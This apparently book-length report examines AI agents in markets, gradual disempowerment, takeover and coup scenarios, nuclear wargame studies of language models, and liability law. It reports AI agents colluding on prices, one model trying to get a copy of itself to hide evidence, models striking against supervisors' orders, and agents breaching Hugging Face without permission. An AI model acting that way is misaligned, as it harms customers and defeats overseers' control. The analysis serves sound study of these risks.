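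### Whether more capable agents would do better

Greater capability should prevent some of these outcomes. A competent agent would have recognized that nobody would pay $23 million for a biology book. A better learner would not give up on a good trade after one loss, so collusion caused by artificial stupidity should disappear. Capability can also increase competition. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, language-model agents earned more than slower learning programs by undercutting them, which lowered prices for customers.

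Other evidence suggests that capable agents are better at colluding. Once the simulated traders were able to plan, they went from holding back to manipulating prices. Fish and colleagues got similar results with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model than GPT-4. They also cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu, in which human managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high. Less skilled managers cut prices more, got into more price wars and earned less. Claude Opus 4.6's price-fixing in the vending-machine simulation also fits this pattern.

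More capable agents might also act alike without coordinating. In *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, klementoninvesting describes a study in which Andrew Lo of MIT and colleagues gave seven language models 64 scenarios about a share. The more capable the model was, the less its valuation changed when the information changed. If that held in real markets, investors who relied on the best models would tend to keep trading in the same direction even as conditions changed.

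Bichler and colleagues explain that in repeated games, players who care enough about future profits can sustain almost anything from full competition to near-monopoly prices. The theory doesn't predict which outcome they will reach. Greater capability probably helps agents sustain whatever arrangement they reach, but whether that arrangement is good depends on their goals and on the market.

The same skill can protect the public. Suppose two banks have each lent to a sound business that could not repay both at once. If both wait, each eventually gets back $100. If one calls in its loan first, it gets $90 and the other gets $40. If both call in their loans, the business fails and each gets $60. A bank does better by waiting only if it believes the other is more than two-thirds likely to wait. Two agents that could predict each other well, or make promises they were sure to keep, would both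 wait, so the banks would recover their money and the business would survive.

The price-setting agents coordinated in a way that benefited their owners at customers' expense. Coordination can also benefit neither group, as when GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. An owner who could not follow what the agents were doing would find it hard to tell these cases apart. The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier expects this to become a general problem in finance. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), he calls it "asymmetric understanding", meaning that agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to anticipate what the agents will do. Market prices would then be harder to interpret, because a sudden rise could result from good news about a company or from a strategy that no human trader could recognise.

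## How delegation could weaken a whole society's control

A bank that can no longer follow what its lending agent is doing could switch it off and hire loan officers again, but it may lose its customers if every other bank keeps its agent. Owners in this position could together give up more control than any of them would choose, without any single disastrous decision. The argument is that competition rewards delegation, the skills and institutions people would need to take over again decline, and switching the agents off becomes too expensive. Decisions about money, law and force then respond less to what people want.

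*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that evidence for one step in such a chain is not evidence for the whole chain. For example, firms may delegate many decisions and still be able to stop.

### Why each firm gains by delegating

Suppose 100 banks each earn $10 million a year with people making the lending decisions. A bank that hands these decisions to an AI agent saves $3 million a year. But each agent also adds to the risk of a shared failure, which costs every bank, including its own, an average of $50,000 a year. A single bank's profit then depends on what the other 99 do:

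| Other banks that delegate | Profit if this bank keeps people in charge | Profit if it delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 million | $12.95 million |
| 50 | $7.50 million | $10.45 million |
| 99 | $5.05 million | $8.00 million |

Whatever the others do, each bank earns $2.95 million more by delegating. So all 100 delegate and earn $8 million each, when they would have earned $10 million each if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In general, suppose delegating saves a firm *g* but costs each of the *n* firms, including itself, *c*. Every firm will delegate if *g* is more than *c*, and all will be worse off if *g* is also less than *nc*.

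The dilemma disappears if the shared cost is small. If it were $20,000 per agent instead of $50,000, the banks would each earn $11 million by delegating, and they would be right to do it. The table also leaves out borrowers, who might get cheaper loans. So the argument depends on how much harm firms do to one another when they delegate, and nobody has measured this.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect strong pressure to delegate in almost every field. Firms can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Firms that employ people must also pay social security contributions and obey labour law, but using AI systems brings few equivalent obligations. Governments face similar pressure because they fear falling behind other governments. In the example, the last bank to keep its loan officers earns $5.05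 million while its rivals earn $8.05 million, so it may go out of business before its decision is proved right.

### Why going back gets harder

The decline in skills can start before AI is good enough to replace anyone. If students expect an agent to make lending decisions by the time they graduate, fewer will study for the job, and banks will spend less on training them. The resulting shortage of loan officers gives banks another reason to use agents. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Grey and Segerie (2025) use "enfeeblement" in *The AI Risk Spectrum* for the wider problem of people coming to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. The experiments in which programmers learned less with AI help show how this might begin, but they tested only one new skill over a short time.

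Suppose a bank discovers that its agent causes $5 million more in losses each year than it saves. In the agent's first year, the bank still employs its loan officers, and switching back costs $2 million, which it recovers in about five months. Ten years later, it would have to recruit and train new officers at a cost of $60 million. If the bank discounts future money at 10% a year, avoiding a $5 million loss every year forever is worth only $50 million today. The bank will therefore keep an agent that it would never have adopted had it known the result, even though the off switch still works.

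*The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, an Indian Express opinion piece by a corporate adviser, warns that a person who can't understand an AI system's reasoning or intervene quickly enough may remain legally responsible for the system but have little real control over it.

A high price does not make a loss of control permanent, though. Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "permanent human disempowerment" only for a state in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term future and has no realistic way to regain it. A bank with a $60 million bill is far from that state, because its losses could grow until the bill was worth paying, or a government could pay it.

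### Christiano's and Critch's scenarios

Two researchers had earlier described how ordinary delegation might lead to such a state. In his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano began with proxy objectives, which are measurable goals that stand in for what people want. He argued that AI makes it much easier to achieve what people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than what they want, such as less crime. For a while, progress on one brings progress on the other, and society seems to prosper. As more decisions pass to systems that pursue the measurable goal, people find it harder to see what is going wrong and to correct it.

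Christiano's second scenario ends more abruptly. Some systems learn to seek influence because influence helps them score well in training. They behave well as long as that serves them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack causes many automated systems to fail together, and people discover they can't restore control.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, described a hypothetical "production web" in 2021. Companies automate their management because automated companies work faster. These companies increasingly trade with one another. Their boards stop understanding what the companies do but are pleased with the profits. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. By then people rely on the companies for too many of their needs to shut them down.

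Critch's scenario doesn't depend on any particular company or AI system. If one company refused to automate, another would take its place, as in the table of banks. So an owner who solved the control problem for its own system would not prevent the outcome. But the scenario requires governments to do nothing through many years of visible damage to land and water, and governments have acted on pollution in the past, though often slowly.

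### The economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues explain why the usual corrections might stop working. Economies and governments now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems can't run without people. Employers need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60% of national output and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI did most of the work, that money would go elsewhere.

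People could lose influence in this way while getting richer. Suppose they control $90 billion of spending in a $100 billion economy, and 30 years later they control $200 billion in a $1,000 billion economy. Their income has more than doubled, but their share of spending has fallen from 90% to 20%, so producers have much less reason to care what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If AI companies have also tripled the price of land and energy by bidding for them, the $200 billion buys only as much of these as $67 billion did before. If this continues until people struggle to meet their basic needs, the disempowerment is absolute.

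The same reasoning applies to culture. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, and a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat material themselves, so harmful ideas could spread further than before. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models adopt the same character. The harm was small, and people spread most of the material, so this is weak evidence that culture could evolve without them.

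Governments depend on people for taxes and staff. States funded by oil need their citizens less, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that they are also less accountable to them. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might become less accountable too. It might also replace soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, with AI, and AI-written laws could become too complicated for people to follow without more AI. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them, though Norway still needs its citizens to staff its army and courts.

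These systems can correct one another, for example when a government regulates a harmful industry. But an industry can also influence the other systems. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes.

The paper describes plausible mechanisms but gives no probabilities. It proposes measurements that would make the argument easier to test, such as AI's share of national output, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and the proportion of major corporate decisions they make. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this kind of scenario, points out that all such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did much of the work, firms and governments would continue to need them.

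### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. In a decisive catastrophe, the more familiar kind, a superintelligence causes a sudden, overwhelming event. The scenarios here are accumulative, meaning that smaller harms, of the kind people usually treat as ethical or social problems, build up until they pass a critical threshold.

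*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the accumulation as a loss of resilience that continues until some event triggers a collapse. Suppose a society can recover from any shock of up to 100 units, and dependence on AI lowers this limit by 5 units a year. A shock of 40 does no lasting damage in the first few years. After 13 years the limit is 35, and the society cannot recover from the same shock. People would probably blame the shock for the collapse, although most of the damage came earlier.

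A decisive catastrophe has a culprit that somebody might have stopped, but an accumulative one can happen even if every owner has full control of its own system until the end. The two can also combine, as in Christiano's second scenario, where years of delegation make a sudden failure impossible to reverse.

### Language models in simulated military crises

Military force is probably the last thing a society would willingly delegate. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But language models may still help write the assessments and options that leaders see, so several researchers have tested what models do in a crisis.

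In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five AI models in charge of imaginary nations. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear weapons. The worst was the only one not trained on human feedback. In later experiments by Xu and colleagues on 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

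In the most widely reported experiment, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced what they intended to do. They then chose their actions at the same time, and could depart from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

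In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. An owner who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it much safer than it was.

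Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose this only once. The other two wars came from a rule that simulated accidents by replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one. These accidents affected 5% to 15% of nuclear-level actions and occurred 46 times in 21 games. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that they could escalate a crisis but never de-escalate it, and argues that the game rewarded aggression.

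A percentage of games also sounds worse than a percentage of decisions. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 32 choices in each. If every choice had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, the proportion of games with at least one would be

1 − 0.9^32 ≈ 97%.

This means that the 95% is compatible with models that choose something else most of the time, though that is little comfort, since one strike could be enough to start a nuclear war. Payne's paper also gives 95% for two measures, the share of games in which both sides signalled that they might use nuclear weapons and the share in which at least one side used them. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to the first.

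Jensen and colleagues replaced long games with single multiple-choice questions. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about an escalating crisis, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose to actually use them in less than 2% of answers, far less often than in Payne's games.

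The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed on just 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. An official who asked only once would not know that the same model might answer differently the next time. Models also chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea but 10% when advising the United States, although some of that gap may reflect real differences in policy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which Jensen and colleagues cite, found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

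Nobody can say whether 8% or 23% is high without people's answers to the same questions. In an earlier US–China wargame that did include experts, models could be more aggressive than the experts were. Panda and Reddie's *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) explains that this is unsurprising because much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because they want to deter others. Their private doubts rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about how people would fight a war. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on an Arctic defence wargame, says that AI-modelled adversaries can also be too rational and miss the psychology of real leaders.

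These experiments support a concern about the advice models give. A government can keep a person in charge of every launch and still come to rely on a system whose recommendation depends on a deadline, the language used or chance. None of the experiments involved an armed force that had handed its decisions to a model.

### Slow adoption and ordinary safeguards

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known reply to these arguments. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly, because a new method has to become a useful product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electric power because they first had to redesign their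 layouts. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most serious. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Failures like this make regulators and buyers cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, since a very capable system can do only what its access and resources allow, and people decide how much of these to give it. They expect ordinary safeguards to work, like the new trading curbs regulators introduced after the flash crash of 2010.

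Evidence from 2026 supports them in some fields but not others. In November a contractor was still replacing an old copper line in the American air traffic control network, so essential infrastructure changes slowly. The agents at OpenAI also failed at more than half the research tasks that take a person a few hours. But software companies are adopting AI far faster than factories adopted electricity. The company that He and colleagues studied roughly doubled its output of code changes in under a year, while people reviewed a shrinking share of them.

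The July breach of Hugging Face is a problem for the claim about power, because OpenAI's agents used their capability to get into systems that nobody had given them permission to enter. The breach fits the claim about safeguards better, because people stopped the agents and OpenAI then tightened its rules, although only after the damage was done.

Slow adoption would give people more time to notice a problem, but it wouldn't necessarily lead them to solve it. Kulveit and colleagues assume gradual progress, and the process they describe could take 50 years as easily as five. They disagree more directly with Narayanan and Kapoor about work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to tasks that AI can't yet do, as they have after every earlier wave of automation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, while AI might also take over the tasks people move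 to. Either could be right, depending on the system. A superintelligence would by definition do practically every kind of mental work better than people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent and decline to predict that far ahead.

### Whether people could recover

Societies have survived enormous shocks. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, and the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million worldwide. Grey and Segerie call such events catastrophic rather than existential because recovery was possible. They add that a permanent collapse of civilisation seems extremely unlikely. Most AI failures would do far less damage than a plague, and a bank, a hospital or even an economy could recover from them.

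People can also take back tasks they have delegated. When its automation failed in October 2025, Amazon disabled the programs responsible worldwide, and engineers restored the service by hand. A society that kept some of its loan officers, pilots and programmers in practice could do this more widely. Suppose a bank has its staff decide 10% of loans without AI, at an extra cost of $300,000 a year, or $3 million over ten years. If this reduces the cost of switching back from $60 million to $20 million, it is worth paying for when the chance of needing to switch is above 7.5%. But the bank then faces the original dilemma on a smaller scale, because rivals that don't spend the $300,000 a year have an advantage over it.

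The historical comparison also leaves out why those recoveries served ordinary people. After the Black Death, workers were scarce, so landowners needed them more, and wages rose in much of western Europe. In an economy that ran mainly on AI, a recovery might not need many people, so output could return to its old level without people regaining their influence. Because this situation would be new, past recoveries offer little guidance in either direction.

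### Owners who keep control and use it against others

Kaushik Basu, a Cornell economist and former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, fears that a few extremely rich people could use AI systems they control to set up an authoritarian world state. In a September 2026 column in Mint, he considers this more likely than AI agents turning against their creators, though he concedes that could also happen. He proposes a special tax on the wealth of the super-rich, with the proceeds going to people on low incomes.

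Basu's column doesn't explain how such a takeover would work, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains much of this. It identifies three conditions that would help a small group seize power. AI systems in the armed forces or government might be loyal to one leader instead of to the law, someone might have built secret loyalties into them, or a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

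Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, which AI could replace. Suppose an illegal order succeeds only if 1,000 officers all obey it, and each has a 1% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Real officers influence one another, and a coup can survive some refusals, so the plotters' true odds are better than this. But 1,000 copies of one AI model would probably all obey or all refuse, so whoever determined the model's response would have decided in advance whether the order succeeded.

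This argument is also an extrapolation, since no group has taken over a state with AI and current agents would make unreliable soldiers. But it does not depend on superintelligence, and it becomes stronger as owners get better at controlling their AI.

### Remedies that work against each other

Measures against one of these dangers can make the other worse. A system that always obeys its owner poses less risk of misalignment, but it will also obey an owner who wants to seize power. Developers could train it to refuse illegal orders, but it might then refuse legal ones by mistake. Someone would also have to decide which orders were illegal, and would gain some of the power the owner had lost.

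Keeping advanced AI in a few well-guarded laboratories makes accidents easier to prevent, but it also concentrates power. Basu favours some spreading among nations, because the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them. But this is a single case from the end of a world war, and each additional owner might make a catastrophic mistake.

Suppose that a lone owner of very powerful AI has a 10% chance of using it to dominate everyone else, that this chance falls in proportion to the number of equal rivals, and that each owner adds an independent 0.1% chance of a catastrophic accident:

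| Owners | Chance of domination | Chance of an accident | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 9.6% |

With these invented figures, ten owners are much safer than one or a hundred. If accidents were ten times as likely, three owners would be safer than ten. Nobody knows the real figures, so people who agree on everything else can disagree about whether to concentrate ownership of AI or spread it.

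Basu's tax has a similar difficulty. It would reduce the power of the richest owners and give people an income that doesn't depend on work. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that when a state becomes the main distributor of wealth from AI, it gains economic power over its citizens and no longer needs their taxes. The tax could therefore protect people from the owners of AI but leave them more dependent on a government with less reason to listen to them.

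## Who pays when an AI decision does harm

Suppose the bank's lending agent wrongly cancels a financially sound builder's credit and the builder goes bankrupt. If nobody can make the bank pay, the builder, its workers and its suppliers bear the loss, and the bank has little financial reason to supervise its agent better. Liability law moves these losses to whoever is responsible. This compensates the victims and should make owners more careful, because preventing harm then costs them less than paying for it.

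### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, an owner pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in 1947. A precaution is reasonable under his test if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Under strict liability, the owner pays however careful it was.

A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss from 2% to 1% passes Hand's test, because it prevents an expected loss of $100 million a year (1% × $10 billion). An owner that could pay the full $10 billion would buy it under either strict liability or negligence. Under strict liability, the safeguard cuts the owner's expected payments from $200 million to $100 million a year. Under negligence, it cuts them to zero, because a careful owner owes nothing even if the loss occurs.

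The rules differ in who bears the remaining 1% risk, which has an expected cost of $100 million a year. If the agent brings in only $80 million a year after the cost of the safeguard, and benefits nobody else, society as a whole would be better off without it. An owner under strict liability would switch it off, but an owner under negligence would keep running it because other people bear the loss.

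This matters more as systems become harder to check. An owner that can't follow a superintelligence's reasoning can't take more care over each decision, and a court would struggle to say which precautions the owner should have taken. The owner still decides whether to use the system and what to connect it to, and strict liability gives it a reason to decide well. But strict liability also discourages useful systems, because an owner pays for all the harm but rarely earns all the benefit. For example, a system that discovers medicines might be worth far more to patients than to the company that runs it.

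### Owners who could not pay

The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that an owner with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause will tend to take too little care, because it can't lose more than it has. Suppose an AI's owner has $1 billion in assets, and a safeguard costing $50 million a year would cut the annual chance of a $10 billion loss by one percentage point. The safeguard would save society an expected $100 million a year. Under strict liability, though, it would save the owner only 1% × $1 billion = $10 million a year, so the owner will not buy it.

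| Owner's assets | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Buys the $50 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $20 million | No |
| $3 billion | $30 million | $60 million | Only under negligence |
| $6 billion | $60 million | $120 million | Yes |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $200 million | Yes |

Negligence works better for the owner with $3 billion because buying the safeguard frees it from all liability. That result depends on a court being able to tell afterwards whether the owner should have bought the safeguard, which becomes difficult with advanced AI.

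Owners can also limit how much they stand to lose. Shareholders in a limited company normally risk only what they invested, so a rich firm might put a dangerous agent into a small subsidiary. Courts sometimes disregard the separation between the two companies, but mainly in cases of fraud or abuse.

A Financial Times column republished by The Irish Times argues that owners, managers and officials should face criminal as well as civil penalties for damage that AI causes. Prison could deter an executive even if the company is nearly worthless, because criminal penalties don't depend on how much money a person has. But serious crimes usually require intent or recklessness, and an executive whose AI agent misread a data feed may have shown neither.

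### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers, because he was flying to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount after his trip. According to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, the answer linked to a page on the airline's site that contradicted it.

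British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found in February 2024 that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, roughly the difference between the two fares, as Mondaq's *Airline Ordered to Compensate a BC Man* reports. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission".

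According to the law firm Lerners, Moffatt had to prove a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, negligence in making it, his reliance on it, and a loss. None of these required anyone to understand how the chatbot worked. One company, the airline, had put the chatbot on its own website, and the tribunal could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's policy. The decision came from a small claims tribunal and does not bind other courts.

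A German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, has since reached a similar result. A clinic's chatbot had falsely told consumers that two doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. The court held the doctors, who manage the company, responsible regardless of what data the chatbot had learned from, though it allowed a further appeal. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the two cases as a possible trend towards holding companies, in effect, strictly liable for their chatbots. Strict liability would go a little beyond Moffatt's case, which the tribunal decided on negligence.

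Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, as it does human staff. An employer generally pays for its employees' negligence at work, even if it chose and supervised them well. Under the same rule, a deployer couldn't escape liability by saying it had supervised its AI carefully. A court would still need a standard for deciding whether the AI's own decision was negligent, since an AI can't be careless in the way a person can. For a lending decision, the court could ask whether a competent loan officer would have made the same one, but that comparison would mean little for a superintelligence whose reasoning no loan officer could follow.

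### Developer, deployer and user

If the lending agent ruins the builder, the bank is the obvious defendant, because it chose the agent and told it what to do. But the laboratory that trained the model may have known that it sometimes misreads company accounts. The mistake might also have started with the supplier of the data feed or the contractor whose software passes orders to the ledger. Each can blame the others, and the builder sees none of their records. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) discuss this as the "many-hands problem". They argue that agents widen the existing gaps between what developers and deployers know, and that duties to disclose information don't close them.

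The best-known American ruling on AI agents in 2026 came in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. In March a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, finding that it needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order because it held that the user, not the AI tool, accesses the site, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains.

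The law firm ZwillGen stresses that the court ruled before any trial, and decided only that these facts did not show access by Perplexity. The ruling doesn't determine who pays when an agent does harm. But if courts applied the same reasoning to claims for damages, a shopper might be liable for something her agent did on its own, even though the company that built the agent had far more control over it.

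Proof gets harder when several agents contribute to a decision. A claimant must normally show that a particular defendant more likely than not caused the loss. Suppose agents belonging to four firms handled the builder's file, and the records suggest that each is equally likely to have made the mistake. Each firm then has a 25% chance of being responsible, so the builder can't win against any of them, even though one of them must be responsible. Courts have occasionally relaxed this rule. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken sue its manufacturers, with each liable in proportion to its market share, because nobody could tell which company had made the pills each mother took. Under that approach, each of the four firms would pay a quarter of the builder's loss.

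Shared models can also make it hard to prove cause. If 100 banks use the same model and all refuse the builder, each can argue that the builder would have failed anyway because the other 99 also refused it. Strict liability would not solve this, because it removes the need to prove fault but not cause. When pricing agents learn to keep prices high without communicating, customers may be unable to identify any faulty decision.

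### European law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

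These rules would help someone injured by a faulty medical AI system much more than they would help the builder. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use solely for work, or the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work. A company that loses its credit can't claim, because it isn't an individual and its loss is purely financial. The claimant also has to show that the product was defective, which broadly means less safe than people are entitled to expect. A system that makes very few mistakes might meet that standard even if one of them is disastrous.

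In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's breach of duty had caused what its AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so the builder's claim would depend on national law.

The EU's AI Act instead sets duties that apply before any harm occurs. Article 14 requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their decisions and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. After a delay agreed in June 2026, the duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Companies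 that break the rules can be fined, but the Act itself gives victims no compensation.

Gardhouse and colleagues think the oversight duties are ill-suited to systems built to work largely without human involvement. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it enters the market and that its risks then stay fairly stable, but an agent chooses its own tools and changes its plans as it works. They also point out that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily high-risk ones. The bank's agent could fall outside the high-risk rules, because the Act's list includes systems that judge the creditworthiness of individuals but not of companies. Even if those rules applied, the bank could appoint a well-trained overseer who had time to read only one cancellation in a hundred.

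### American law

In the United States, such claims depend mostly on each state's ordinary law of negligence and product liability. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no American decision comparable to Moffatt's case. According to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026), companies sued over breaches by AI agents will probably argue that they took reasonable security measures and could not have foreseen what the agent did. A new California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute cause and foreseeability, or say that others share the blame.

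Each incident makes it harder for a developer to argue that the next one was unforeseeable. OpenAI's staff had seen an agent reach the internet without permission weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer whose agents now do something similar could hardly call it unforeseeable, even if the agents used a method nobody had thought of, because courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact details. The same reasoning could apply to the owner of a superintelligence, who could not predict which decisions would go wrong but could predict that some would. A court might find the owner negligent for deploying the system without preparing for that.

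### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would deal with the judgment-proof problem. If the owner with $1 billion had to insure against the full $10 billion loss, a premium equal to the expected loss would be $200 million a year without the safeguard and $100 million with it. The owner would then buy the safeguard, because it would cost $50 million and save $100 million. This works only if the insurer can tell that the safeguard is in place and knows how much it reduces the risk. Car insurers have records of millions of accidents, but nobody has comparable records for AI agents, least of all for losses of this size.

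Shared models make the insurer's problem worse. Suppose it covers 100 banks, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million claim. If the banks' failures are independent, $500 million will cover the claims in all but about one year in 2,000. If all the banks use one model and fail together, the average cost is the same, but the insurer needs $10 billion available.

Insurers have begun to protect themselves from AI claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available for general liability policies. If a firm's policy has such an exclusion, victims can collect on excluded claims only from the firm's own assets. If governments required insurance for AI agents that insurers refused to cover, they would in effect ban those agents. That might be the right result for an agent that could cause a $10 billion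 loss and whose risk nobody is willing to estimate, but the requirement would also keep harmless agents off the market if insurers excluded all agents.

Nuclear power offers a middle course. Each American operator buys $500 million of private insurance for a site, and the operators jointly contribute to losses above that. The law caps their total liability at about $16 billion. Because each operator helps pay for the others' accidents, each has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. AI companies could form a similar pool, though if their liability were also capped, the public would bear any losses above the cap.

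### Legal personality and Argentina's "non-human corporations"

Another idea is to make the AI system itself pay. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider treating the most advanced robots as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, distinguishes two reasons to grant legal personality. It can be convenient, as with companies, or an entity can deserve it, as people do. He finds neither sufficient for AI at present. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay, which Chesterman calls "an empty formality" if the car owns nothing. He would instead impose strict duties of oversight on people and companies and require them to have enough money to cover potential harm.

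Argentina's government has come closest to trying something like it. In May 2026 it submitted a bill to replace the country's general companies law, in force since 1972. The bill, as quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, defines an "automated company" as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human staff for its ordinary operation. Such a company would be liable with its own assets for damage its AI caused.

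Argentina's bill gives legal personality to a company that uses AI, not to the AI system, and requires a human administrator to oversee the company, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. President Javier Milei promoted these companies as "non-human corporations". The bill's most autonomous form is a decentralised organisation that runs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that even this form would need a human legal representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

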